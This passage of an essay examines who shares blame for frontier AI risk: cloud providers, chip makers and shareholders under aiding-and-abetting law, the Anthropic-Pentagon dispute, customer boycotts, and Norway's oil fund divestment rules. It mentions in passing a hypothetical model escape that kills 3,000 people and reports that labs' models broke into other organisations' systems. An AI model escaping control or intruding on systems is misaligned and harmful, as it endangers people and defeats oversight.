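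To show that anyone aided the lab, the families must first show that the lab did wrong. That was easy in the nightclub case, but training a model is normally lawful. The families would say that continuing after the evaluator's report was reckless. If they could prove only carelessness, some courts would reject the aiding claim, because judges disagree about whether anyone can aid and abet carelessness. Their case would be much stronger if the state had required outside tests before large training runs and the provider knew that the lab had skipped them.

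#### The cloud provider

The cloud provider rented the lab 100,000 chips, designed the system around its needs and kept engineers working on the project for 90 days after the report came out. The table compares the provider with the burglar's partner and with Twitter on the six factors.

| Factor | Linda Hamilton | Twitter | The cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong | Burglary that led to a killing | A mass shooting | Reckless training that led to 3,000 deaths |
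| Amount of help | Bookkeeping that turned stolen goods into wealth | A platform with no known link to the shooting | Nearly all the computing, plus engineers |
| Presence | Absent | Absent | Absent in person, but its machines ran the training |
| Relationship | Lived with the burglar | The same as with its other users | A long contract and a system built for the lab |
| State of mind | Knew of the thefts and helped them pay | Knew that ISIS used its platform but did not want to help it | Knew of the report, and wanted the training to succeed but nobody to die |
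| Duration | Five years | Several years | 90 days after the report |

The provider is much closer to Hamilton than to Twitter in how much it helped and in its relationship with the lab. It can't say that it treated the lab like everybody else. Its best defence is its state of mind, because it hoped that nothing would go wrong.

Whether that defence works depends on what the provider had to intend. Thomas discussed a man who helps others break into a building at night. Without his knowledge, they light torches to see by and accidentally start a fire. He can be liable for the fire, though he didn't want one, because he intended to help with the break-in and the fire was foreseeable. The families would argue that the provider intended to help with the training and that an escape was foreseeable from the evaluator's report. The provider would reply that the man knew he was joining something illegal,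 whereas it was helping a customer do something lawful. The claim would probably survive an early attempt to dismiss it, though a jury might well reject it. If the provider had only rented out standard computers and had never seen the report, the claim would probably fail at the start.

The families could also sue the provider for negligence, which requires neither knowledge of a wrong nor any wish to help. They would have to prove that the provider owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the deaths. Duty is the main obstacle, because American courts do not generally expect people to control what others do. But many states recognise negligent entrustment, which can make people liable for handing a dangerous thing to someone they have reason to think will misuse it. Lending a car to a known reckless driver is the standard example, so Anna might have to pay the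 cyclist whom Ben injured. Like Anna, a cloud provider lends out its property and can take it back. Judges would still have to extend a rule about cars and guns to computing, and some would leave that to the legislature.

If the families won, the provider might have to pay the $22 billion that the lab can't. A person who aids a wrong can be liable for all the harm it does, as Hamilton was for Halberstam's death, though some states divide damages by fault. The lab may have agreed by contract to cover such costs, but a bankrupt company's promise is worth little.

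#### The chip maker

The chip maker sold its processors to the cloud provider perhaps two years before the accident, when nobody had reported any danger in this lab's models. Like the gun makers, it sold through a middleman on terms it offered to others. A claim for aiding and abetting would almost certainly fail on those facts.

The families' case would be stronger if the chip maker had delivered another 50,000 processors directly to the lab a week after the report. They could then point to Thomas's remark about dangerous wares. But a processor is not dangerous by itself in the way morphine is. The morphine company should also have noticed that its customer was ordering far more than a doctor could use, whereas 50,000 processors is a normal order for a frontier lab.

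A negligence claim would also be difficult. The chips worked as the maker intended, so the families could not complain of a defect, and a seller who no longer controls the goods resembles Anna less than a cloud provider does. The chip maker would also argue that the lab could have bought equivalent chips from a competitor. That may be a poor moral excuse, but it can defeat a negligence claim on causation, the point on which the Ukrainians who sued over chips in Russian missiles first lost. The argument would be weaker if chips were scarce, because the chip maker's refusal might then have delayed the training by months.

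#### The shareholder

Because of limited liability, the insurance company owes the families nothing as an owner. In narrow cases, a court may make an owner pay if the company it owns shares in was a sham, for instance because the controlling shareholder treated the company's bank account as his own, but a holder of 0.5% could hardly have done that.

An insurer that had itself done wrong would lose that protection, but this insurer bought its shares from other investors, so it gave no assistance. Its silence at the annual meeting would count against it under the Guiding Principles but not in court.

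A venture fund that invested $200 million after the report, on condition that the lab launch the model by June, would be at greater legal risk. The families could argue that the fund encouraged the reckless act and paid for part of it. The law would then treat the fund as a helper, so being a shareholder would be no defence. The fund would argue, as the cloud provider does, that it wanted a launch and not a disaster. An investor who bought new shares in a large public offering gave the lab money but set no conditions, and it would be very hard to prove that this investor meant to assist any particular training run.

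### Blame or useful commerce

So the cloud provider faces some risk from lawsuits, the chip maker much less, and the ordinary shareholder almost none. Low legal risk doesn't show that the chip maker and the shareholder did nothing wrong.

There is a case for reading the rules that way. Thomas grounded the doctrine in culpability, and courts applying it consider much the same things as Lepora and Goodin do: what the helper knew, how much she contributed and what she wanted. Most people would blame Hamilton for helping a burglar but would not blame a phone company for its customers' drug deals. The high bar also makes sense because blame comes in degrees, while a court that finds a company liable may make it pay for everything. If the cloud provider deserves a tenth of the blame for the 3,000 deaths, a bill for $22 billion is far too large, and not holding the provider liable at all may be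 the smaller mistake.

The rules can also protect businesses from people with a fair grievance. Thomas worried that ordinary merchants could become liable for any misuse of their goods. Mayer Brown (2023), a law firm, lists energy companies, media outlets, banks and drug companies among the legitimate businesses that victims of terrorism have sued for aiding it. *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (Livshiz, Harkness and colleagues) describes human rights claims against multinationals as expensive to defend and likely to last for years, whatever their merits. If cloud companies were liable for their customers' crimes, they would have to read customers' files and might refuse anyone who looked risky. Society may reasonably let some blameworthy suppliers escape liability to avoid this.

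In her dissent in the Cisco case, Sotomayor doubted that the human rights cases were ever much of a burden, citing a study that found only 300 lawsuits had ever been filed under the Alien Tort Statute up to 2022. Barrett pointed out that some defendants had paid large settlements, although a settlement may mean that the company had done something wrong.

The second reading fits the gun and Cisco rulings better. Congress shielded the gun industry from claims that other manufacturers face, and the justices rejected the Falun Gong members' claims without asking whether Cisco had helped to torture them. The Taamneh ruling is the best evidence for the first reading, because the justices looked closely at what the companies had done and found little to condemn. Cox falls in between. It kept taking money from particular customers it knew were breaking the law, which ties it more closely to the wrong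 than Twitter was tied to the gunman's, but cutting a whole household off the internet over pirated songs is a harsh remedy.

Even the Taamneh test differs from morality in how it treats ignorance. Passing on most content without inspecting it helped the platforms' defense. A cloud provider that asks labs about their training plans, as a careful supplier should, will learn things that a lawyer can later use to show it knew of a danger. A provider that asks nothing is safer under Taamneh, but Lepora and Goodin would blame it for not knowing, and the Swiss rule that Hellerstein applied might have made it liable.

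Legislators could remove that advantage. Congress created the claim that Alassaf's relatives used in their suit in 2016, after some courts had ruled that victims could not sue people who merely helped terrorists. It could pass a similar law for AI that makes suppliers share liability for any resulting harm if they keep serving a lab after an independent evaluator has reported a specific danger. To stop suppliers from avoiding these reports, the law could require labs to send them to every company that provides computing for the training run. A rule this narrow would not affect phone networks or ordinary merchants.

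## Customers who pay for frontier AI

Customers pay a lab for a service, and the lab can spend that money on its next model. Customers can usually leave more easily than shareholders in a private company or suppliers tied to a long contract. In early 2026, one large customer pressed a lab to drop its limits, and many ordinary users left another lab on moral grounds.

### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. But its terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which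 weapons kill without a person making the decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a forbidden use, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow the terms.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or use an emergency law to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. He also made a version of the replaceability argument, saying that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

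Amodei refused, though he does not oppose military AI. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, although the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions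 but wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

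The Pentagon has a reasonable case. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). A military that relies on a tool needs to know the vendor won't restrict it during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. It is also uncomfortable for a private company to decide which lawful things an elected government may do.

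These are good reasons for the Pentagon to change suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do, but they don't justify trying to ruin a supplier that declines. Hegseth had also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The agreement was worth $100 million a year, about 1% of Anthropic's annual rate of sales at the end of 2025. Anthropic told the court in Washington that the designation could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

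Under the UN human rights office's reasoning about banks, a customer that will buy only if a lab removes a safeguard is encouraging the harm that the safeguard prevents, and so shares more responsibility than one that merely pays. The two limits concerned how the military used Claude, not how Anthropic trained its next model, but a buyer could use the same pressure against a safety test that delays a release. Seventeen former national security officials warned that the ruling could discourage labs from adopting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

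### Quitting ChatGPT

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, and many who left switched to Claude.

The effect of such a campaign is hard to measure. Organisers can count the people who say they have joined, but some may never cancel, and free users who leave don't reduce subscription income. Counts of people deleting the app are harder to inflate, but they include people who keep paying or reinstall it a month later. The number of paying users who leave and stay away is what matters to OpenAI.

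If a million subscribers paying $20 a month left permanently, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year, about 0.2% of the $122 billion it raised from investors in March 2026. A boycott of that size could embarrass the company and unsettle its staff, but it could not stop a training run.

People who switched from ChatGPT to Claude kept paying for frontier AI. Switching makes sense for someone who objected to OpenAI's military work, since it rewards the lab that kept its limits on military use. It does much less for someone who fears that the race between labs will end in catastrophe, because the money only moves from one competitor to another. To reduce their support for the race, they would have to use less AI or choose a smaller model from a company outside it.

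### What business customers pay for

The investment site InterCapital estimated before Anthropic's public offering that about 85% of the company's revenue came from businesses, while OpenAI's came mainly from consumers. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic led the AI race in June largely because it had focused on business customers early.

Customers buy much of their frontier AI through the cloud marketplaces of companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A retailer that buys Claude this way may have no direct dealings with Anthropic, so any complaint would go first to a cloud company that also invests in the lab.

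Customers have paid for much more of Anthropic's work than the attention to its fundraising suggests. By the end of June 2026, the company had used about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors, while customers paid it $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. Investors' money still matters, because cloud companies would be unlikely to accept hundreds of billions of dollars in promises from a company with no reserves.

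Suppose a retailer spends $10 million a year on Claude. Anthropic's costs were only slightly higher than its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so we can treat the two as equal when estimating what that contract pays for.

1. Assume that computing makes up 60% of Anthropic's costs. Then $6 million of the retailer's money goes on computing.
2. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That comes to about $4 million.
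3. At most 27% went on serving customers, or about $1.6 million.
4. The remaining $4.4 million pays for salaries, sales and other costs, along with a little computing that the estimate leaves unassigned.

About 40% of the contract goes towards developing new models. This estimate is somewhat too high, because some of Anthropic's own use of Claude is routine office work. If computing were only 40% of costs, the share would fall to about 26%.

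The average may understate what Anthropic would lose if the retailer left. Anthropic would save the $1.6 million in computing and perhaps another $1.4 million in sales and support, but it would still pay its researchers the same salaries. It would then have $7 million less to spend on development or anything else. If another company took the retailer's place the next day, though, Anthropic would lose almost nothing.

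An investor who buys $10 million of newly issued Anthropic shares pays the company once. The retailer would contribute $4 million a year to development and pass that total in the third year, though the investor also shares in the profits. Few people would think of the retailer as a backer of AI research, and its managers probably don't either.

### After the summer's break-ins

Business customers did not leave en masse after the labs disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic took in $16.9 billion between July and September, more than in the previous six months combined. Some customers may have left while others bought more, and stricter contract terms wouldn't show up in the revenue total either.

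US Census Bureau surveys show a similar pattern across companies. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that among American firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from 33% in January to 42% by August 2026. Those figures cover every kind of AI, and August was early for companies to react.

The Pentagon left Anthropic only after the two quarreled over limits. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department was preparing for the move by September. In 2026, Anthropic lost a famous customer by insisting on two safeguards, while disclosing that its models had broken into real systems did no visible harm to its sales, so a lab that responded only to revenue would wrongly treat the safeguards as the bigger problem.

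### Does a buyer share the blame?

Suppose Ben, the reckless driver who borrowed Anna's car, now drives a taxi. Carla takes it to work every morning because it is quick and cheap. She has never asked him to speed, but she has seen how he drives, and her fares pay for his petrol.

Carla might say that she is buying a ride and is responsible only for her own behaviour in the taxi. A company that pays for Claude to answer customers' emails can likewise say that it is responsible only for checking the answers and protecting personal data, and that the training of future models is a matter for Anthropic and the government. We usually treat buyers this way, and shopping would be impossible if everybody had to investigate everything a seller did with the money.

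The reply that a seller's conduct is none of the buyer's business is strongest when the buyer has no reason to suspect a problem. Once Carla has watched Ben run a red light, she can't say that about his driving. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company also can't look only at its own conduct, so a clothing brand can't ignore fire risks in the factories that sew its shirts.

The comparison with clothing brands is weaker for a customer that needs one model for a year and then stops buying. A factory makes the shirt the brand sells, but this customer didn't order the lab's next model. Most business buyers, however, expect each new model as soon as it appears, and some choose a lab because they think it will stay ahead, so they are paying partly for the race to build better models.

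The purchase contributes less if another customer is waiting, as in the retailer's case. Budolfson's point about slack in supply chains also applies, since a lab with $131 billion in reserve can absorb the loss of a $10 million contract. So contribution is a fairly weak reason to blame one buyer while demand exceeds supply, but a stronger reason to blame large buyers as a group.

Customers can also endorse a lab, and the effect of this depends less on how much they spend. Before the dispute, the Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it top secret clearance. Other buyers could reasonably take this as a sign that the company was trustworthy, although the checks covered secrecy and security, not the risk of losing control of AI. A hospital or bank that appears in a lab's advertising sends a similar signal. It can limit the effect by refusing to let the lab use its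 name, or by saying publicly what it has and hasn't checked.

Carla would be more to blame if she tipped Ben for arriving early, because the tip would encourage him to rush. A buyer likewise encourages haste if it threatens to leave unless a model arrives by June, or rewards whichever lab releases first.

### What experts expect and what companies admit

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts who is responsible for dealing with AI's risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts judged 24 risks, such as discrimination, cyberattacks and labs racing at the expense of safety.

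The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments took no new measures. "Catastrophic" was defined broadly as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% if organisations and governments took practical, cost-effective measures. These figures summarise the experts' beliefs about events with no track record.

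For responsibility, the experts used a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Here are the typical median ratings:

| Who | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | 4 to 5 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4 to 5 |
| People affected by AI | 2 to 3 |
| AI users | 3 at most |

The experts' moderate rating for users only weakly supports buyers who say that safety is the lab's job. The experts counted a company that puts AI into its own operations or products as a deployer, not a user, so the rating fits an employee who types questions into Claude better than the retailer that bought it for 5,000 staff. A rating of 3 also still means some responsibility, and a high rating for developers doesn't reduce anyone else's.

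Suppliers of computing also got comparatively low ratings, which Nvidia could cite in its defence. The ratings combined what an actor ought to do, what it can do and how far it causes the harm, so suppliers may have scored low partly because the experts doubted they could fix the problem. Investors weren't among the seven groups rated.

The same team then checked whether large companies mention these risks in public. They read 539 documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, including an annual report from each. A language model did the first sorting, and human reviewers checked the results.

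Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, plus or minus 8 points. Discrimination was the most common risk, mentioned by 41 of the top 100. None of the top 100 mentioned the danger of labs racing at the expense of safety, which the Delphi experts had ranked among the most severe. Only two of the 200 companies mentioned misalignment (AI acting against its makers' or users' intentions), and both were technology or media companies.

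A company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it, so the omission doesn't prove neglect. The researchers emailed companies to invite corrections, and 16 of the 173 they reached replied. Still, the study makes it doubtful that many buyers ask their AI suppliers about losing control of a model. If they did, the subject would probably appear in at least a few of the 539 documents.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded both studies and reviewed their design. The researchers say the bank did not influence the results, which do not reflect well on large companies.

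### What a contract could require

Companies already question software suppliers about data protection before they sign or renew a contract, and could add terms about the lab's own conduct:

| Term | What it achieves | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The lab tells customers promptly when any of its models gets into a system without permission, including during tests | Buyers don't have to learn of it from the news | The lab decides what counts as an incident unless the contract defines it |
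| The lab keeps its promise to admit outside evaluators and shares a summary of their findings | A public promise becomes a contractual duty | Few buyers have staff who can judge the findings |
| The customer may leave without penalty if an evaluator reports a specific danger and the lab doesn't fix it | Unsafe conduct puts revenue at risk | Leaving does little if others take the customer's place |
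| The lab gives notice before replacing one model with another, with time for tests | The customer can check its own use | It may do nothing about how the lab trains |

The third term works only if the customer can leave, so a buyer should build its systems to run on more than one lab's models. Government contractors learned this from the Pentagon dispute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors relying on Claude face legal risk and disruption until Anthropic wins its case.

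The retailer's $10 million is about one part in 4,400 of Anthropic's annualized revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The retailer can't dictate terms, and a small firm that signs up online can't even ask for them. But 440 customers of the retailer's size would account for about a tenth of the revenue. They could adopt the same clauses through a trade association, as banks and insurers often do with standard contracts. An agreement to ask for the same safety information would probably worry competition authorities less than an agreement to stop buying.

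Governments have more power than private customers. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which changed the terms for all its suppliers at once. A government could use the same method to require outside testing before it buys a model. Unlike a retailer, it could enforce the clause with its own inspectors, but it would have to care more about the tests than about getting the model quickly.

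## Norway's oil fund and the effect of selling shares

Norway's oil fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global, is the biggest state investor in the world. It holds the country's savings from oil and gas, and the central bank, Norges Bank, manages it. The fund owns stakes in more than 7,000 companies, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an article from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH). For about twenty years the fund refused to own companies involved in certain grave wrongs. Parliament suspended that rule in November 2025, when it seemed likely to apply to Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, all of which finance and supply frontier AI. An owner who is uneasy about such companies has to ask whether selling their shares would change anything, and whether to sell even if it wouldn't.

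### Holding the door for a bank robber

In 2002 the Norwegian government asked a committee under Hans Petter Graver, a law professor, to propose ethical guidelines for the fund. The government's *The Petroleum Fund*, an English version of the 2003 report, gives the committee's reasoning. Trading in shares has no direct effect on a company's cash, so an owner's investment is rarely necessary for a wrong. The committee thought an owner could still be an accomplice, just as somebody who holds the door open for a bank robber shares the guilt even if the robber could easily have got out without help. But gaining from the crime is not enough by itself, since the robber's children aren't accomplices even though his robberies pay for their upbringing.

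The committee concluded that owning shares in a company that can be expected to commit grossly unethical acts may count as complicity. The owner wants a return from that particular company, forms a lasting connection with it, and could have invested elsewhere.

These reasons show a connection, but not that the owner helps the company the way the man at the door helps the robber. Kutz's idea of participatory intention doesn't show this either, because a fund that owns a little of everything hardly intends to do its part in any one company's plans.

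The economist Tjøtta (2026), in *Fra ekspertetikk til folkemoral*, also objects that the robbery in the example has already happened, while the company's wrong is only expected. That difference matters less than he thinks, because a person can also hold the door for a robber on his way in. He argues more convincingly that experts who reason by comparison with agreed cases can justify almost any exclusion. He proposes that Norges Bank ask twelve randomly chosen Norwegians to vote on each company, in secret and without giving reasons, and exclude it if at least ten vote to do so. Such a jury could show whether ordinary people find a holding intolerable, but the company would not learn what it had to change.

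The Norwegian government's (2004) first guidelines required the fund to avoid investments with an unacceptable risk "that the Fund is contributing to" unethical acts. The later version that parliament suspended, the government's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies from the Government Pension Fund*, instead refers to an unacceptable risk that "the company contributes to or is responsible for" wrongs such as serious human rights violations or severe environmental damage. Officials applying the later version had to judge only the company and no longer had to show that the fund was complicit.

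### What the Council on Ethics did

An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and advised Norges Bank, which decided whether to exclude them. Some companies were excluded almost automatically because of what they made, such as tobacco or nuclear weapons. Other exclusions depended on a company's conduct and took months or years of investigation.

*The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, by the Council on Ethics, reports that Norges Bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's advice, out of more than 1,000 cases the Council assessed. The bank excluded another 65 over coal without the Council's involvement. Graver's committee had decided that the fund should sell only to avoid complicity in future wrongs, so the bank did not aim to punish anyone, and a company's past mattered mainly as evidence of what it would do next.

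The difficult cases concerned companies that had helped others do wrong. The Council read "contributes" in its everyday sense and did not require complicity in the legal sense. It asked how close the company was to the violation, and accepted a looser link if the violation was especially serious and foreseeable. In wars, it asked how much the company's work mattered to the violation and whether the company had specially adapted its products for the conflict. The separate area of Azure that Microsoft set up for Unit 8200 could have counted against the company on the last point, although its decision to disable the services would have counted in its favour.

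A frontier lab would have been a novel case, since the listed kinds of conduct did not include creating catastrophic risk. But the phrase "unacceptable risk" suits AI better than the Arms Trade Treaty's "overriding" does, because how much risk people accept normally depends on how bad the outcome would be. The lab in the earlier examples trained a larger model despite the evaluator's report. If the Council regarded that decision as itself a serious violation, it would only need to ask whether the managers were likely to carry on, and would not have to estimate the chance of a disaster.

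### Why parliament stopped the sales

In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, an American maker of construction machinery, because Israeli forces were using its bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The Trump administration protested. Tollersrud (2026) reports in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* that Jens Stoltenberg, Norway's finance minister and a former head of NATO, also saw an imminent danger that the same reasoning would force the fund to sell its shares in a large American technology company. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet all sold cloud services to Israel.

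Parliament asked for a review on 4 November. Three days later the government appointed a committee and issued temporary rules, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). Under these rules the Council still investigates companies, but it sends its findings to Norges Bank privately and can't recommend excluding them. The bank talks to the companies, votes its shares, and may sell them only as part of its ordinary management. The bank sold nothing on ethical grounds in the following eleven months, according to a Reuters report published by MyJoyOnline, *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*.

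The fund is worth $2.3 trillion, of which about 70%, or $1.6 trillion, is in shares. Ten companies, mostly American technology giants, account for more than a fifth of the value of those shares, or over $320 billion. Suppose the three cloud companies make up a tenth of the shares, or $160 billion. If they outperformed the rest of the market by three percentage points in a year, the fund would miss out on $4.8 billion by having sold them. That is about 0.2% of its total value, compared with an expected real return of about 3% a year.

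The three companies could just as well do worse than the market, and then the fund would gain by selling them. Hoepner and Schopohl (2018), in *On the Price of Morals in Markets*, found that the companies excluded by Norway's fund and Sweden's public pension funds had not, as a group, earned abnormal returns, so the exclusions had not generally cost the funds anything. But none of those exclusions was as large as selling the biggest companies in the world would be, and the main drawback of doing that would be that the fund's returns would fluctuate much more relative to the index.

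Stoltenberg argues that the fund exists to own a slice of the whole market for the benefit of present and future Norwegians. It pays for about a quarter of public spending, and a single exclusion can now cost far more than it once could. He also argues that civilian and military technology have become hard to tell apart. The government worries that foreigners will mistake the fund's choices for Norwegian foreign policy. More than half of the money is invested in the United States, but ministers deny that fear of Washington led to the suspension.

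Critics reply that Norway gave up its principles as soon as they became expensive. Martin Sandbu, a Norwegian commentator at the *Financial Times* whom Tollersrud quotes, thinks that weakening the Council will encourage foreign and domestic interests to put more pressure on the government. Exempting the largest companies is also unfair to smaller ones, and the largest are often those that can do the most damage. Campaigners at Norsk Folkehjelp, a Norwegian aid organisation, cite a survey in which 73% of Norwegians said they would rather the fund earned a little less if that helped to prevent human rights violations. However, it is easy to agree to "a little less", and people might answer differently if the question mentioned Microsoft and Amazon.

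### What the review recommended

Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, delivered the committee's report, *En ansvarlig, finansiell forvaltning* ("Responsible Financial Management"), on 15 October 2026. The Norwegian government's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026) links to the full text. The economist Alexander Cappelen, one of the committee's nine members, had also served on Graver's committee and written its appendix on the basic ethical questions.

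Gjedrem's committee would make engagement with a company the normal first response, with exclusion as an option if that fails. The Council would still assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them, and Norges Bank would decide. The committee would also let the fund invest in nuclear weapons makers based in allied countries that the non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers. *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026) adds that financial considerations could sometimes outweigh ethical ones.

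According to NHH, the committee wants the names of excluded companies and the reasons for excluding them to remain public. Tollersrud reports that the Council's advice to the bank would be secret. These accounts could both be right if the bank publishes its own reasons, but the public would then see only the bank's explanation, and only for companies it excluded.

The reaction focused mainly on nuclear weapons. Fawzi Warsame, who leads the governing Labour Party's youth wing, objected, "We can't rely on earning money at the risk of wiping out humanity" (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026). The Socialist Left and the Greens, whose votes Labour needs for its budget, were also hostile, while the right-wing Progress Party approved. The government expects to make its own proposal in spring 2027.

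If parliament adopts these changes, a lab that becomes a large part of the index will be harder to exclude than a small one. The bank would have to try engagement first and could consider the financial cost of selling, and its own returns would suffer if it sold. This may still be reasonable, depending on whether selling the shares would achieve anything.

### From a sale to a cancelled data centre

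People who want investors to sell usually have something like the following chain in mind.

1. Some investors sell a company's shares and refuse to buy them back.
2. The price falls until other investors are willing to hold the extra shares.
3. Buyers at the lower price expect a higher return on their money. That expected return is the company's cost of capital, which it has to offer whenever it raises more.
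4. Projects that would have paid for themselves at the old cost no longer do, so the company invests less.

Every step is sound, and the question is how large the effect is. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen worked it out in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). For shares about as volatile as the market as a whole, a simple version of their formula is

rise in the cost of capital = P × D/(1 − D) × T × (1 − ρ²)

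P is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets. D is the fraction of all investors' money that belongs to those who refuse to hold the targeted companies, and T is those companies' share of the stock market. The remaining investors have to hold a fraction D/(1 − D) more of the target than they otherwise would. ρ is the correlation between the target's returns and those of other shares. If ρ were 1, the remaining investors could replace other shares with the target's without extra risk, so they would not ask for a higher return.

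Suppose a campaign targets the labs and their main suppliers, which together make up 20% of the market. P is 5% and ρ is 0.8, so 1 − ρ² is 0.36. If investors with a tenth of all the money take part, the cost of capital rises by 0.05 × 0.111 × 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.0004, or 0.04 percentage points. Suppose also that one of the companies can build a data centre for $10 billion that will earn $1 billion a year indefinitely. At a cost of capital of 9%, the data centre is worth $1 billion ÷ 0.09 = $11.11 billion, so the company builds it.

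| Who refuses to hold the shares | Rise in cost of capital (percentage points) | Value of the data centre | Does the company build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | $11.11 billion | Yes |
| Norway's fund alone (about 1.5% of the money) | 0.005 | $11.10 billion | Yes |
| Investors with 10% of the money | 0.04 | $11.06 billion | Yes |
| Investors with 50% of the money | 0.36 | $10.68 billion | Yes |
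| Investors with 80% of the money | 1.44 | $9.58 billion | No |

The company cancels the project only if investors with about 74% of the money refuse to hold its shares. Berk and van Binsbergen similarly judged that real campaigns have too small an effect to alter companies' investment decisions. They could not detect any change in the cost of capital when companies joined or left an index of socially responsible firms.

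The formula probably understates the effect for AI, because AI shares are more volatile than the market. If they are twice as volatile, each figure in the second column is four times as large, and investors with about 41% of the money could stop the data centre, though that is still far more than any ethical campaign has mobilised.

Economists also disagree about how easily other buyers step in. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimates that moving a dollar into the US stock market from elsewhere raises the market's total value by about five dollars, much more than standard models predict. But the effect on a single company can be small. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2022) reports that joining the S&P 500, which obliges index funds to buy a company's shares, raised the share price by about 7% in the 1990s and by less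 than 1% in the 2010s. Index funds' purchases of Anthropic's shares after its listing may therefore have added only a little to the offer price, though the effect could have been larger than usual because a newly listed company has relatively few shares in circulation.

None of this applies to a young private lab. It has only a handful of possible funders, so each refusal has a much larger effect than selling shares on the stock exchange.

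### What past campaigns achieved

The campaign against apartheid is the usual example of successful divestment. Universities, churches and pension funds sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa, and many companies left the country. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) tested whether the campaign had affected financial markets. They compared share price movements around key announcements, such as new laws and companies' decisions to leave, with the movements they would have expected given the rest of the market. They found little discernible effect on the companies, the banks that lent to South Africa, or South Africa's own markets. In their view, investors had treated the boycott as a "sideshow".

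Their main explanation is that South Africa was a tiny part of the companies' business. Frontier AI is nearly all of Anthropic's business, so a campaign that led to limits on training would lower its share price much more. A study of share prices also can't measure political effects, and the campaign against South Africa may have helped bring about the sanctions that the US Congress imposed in 1986.

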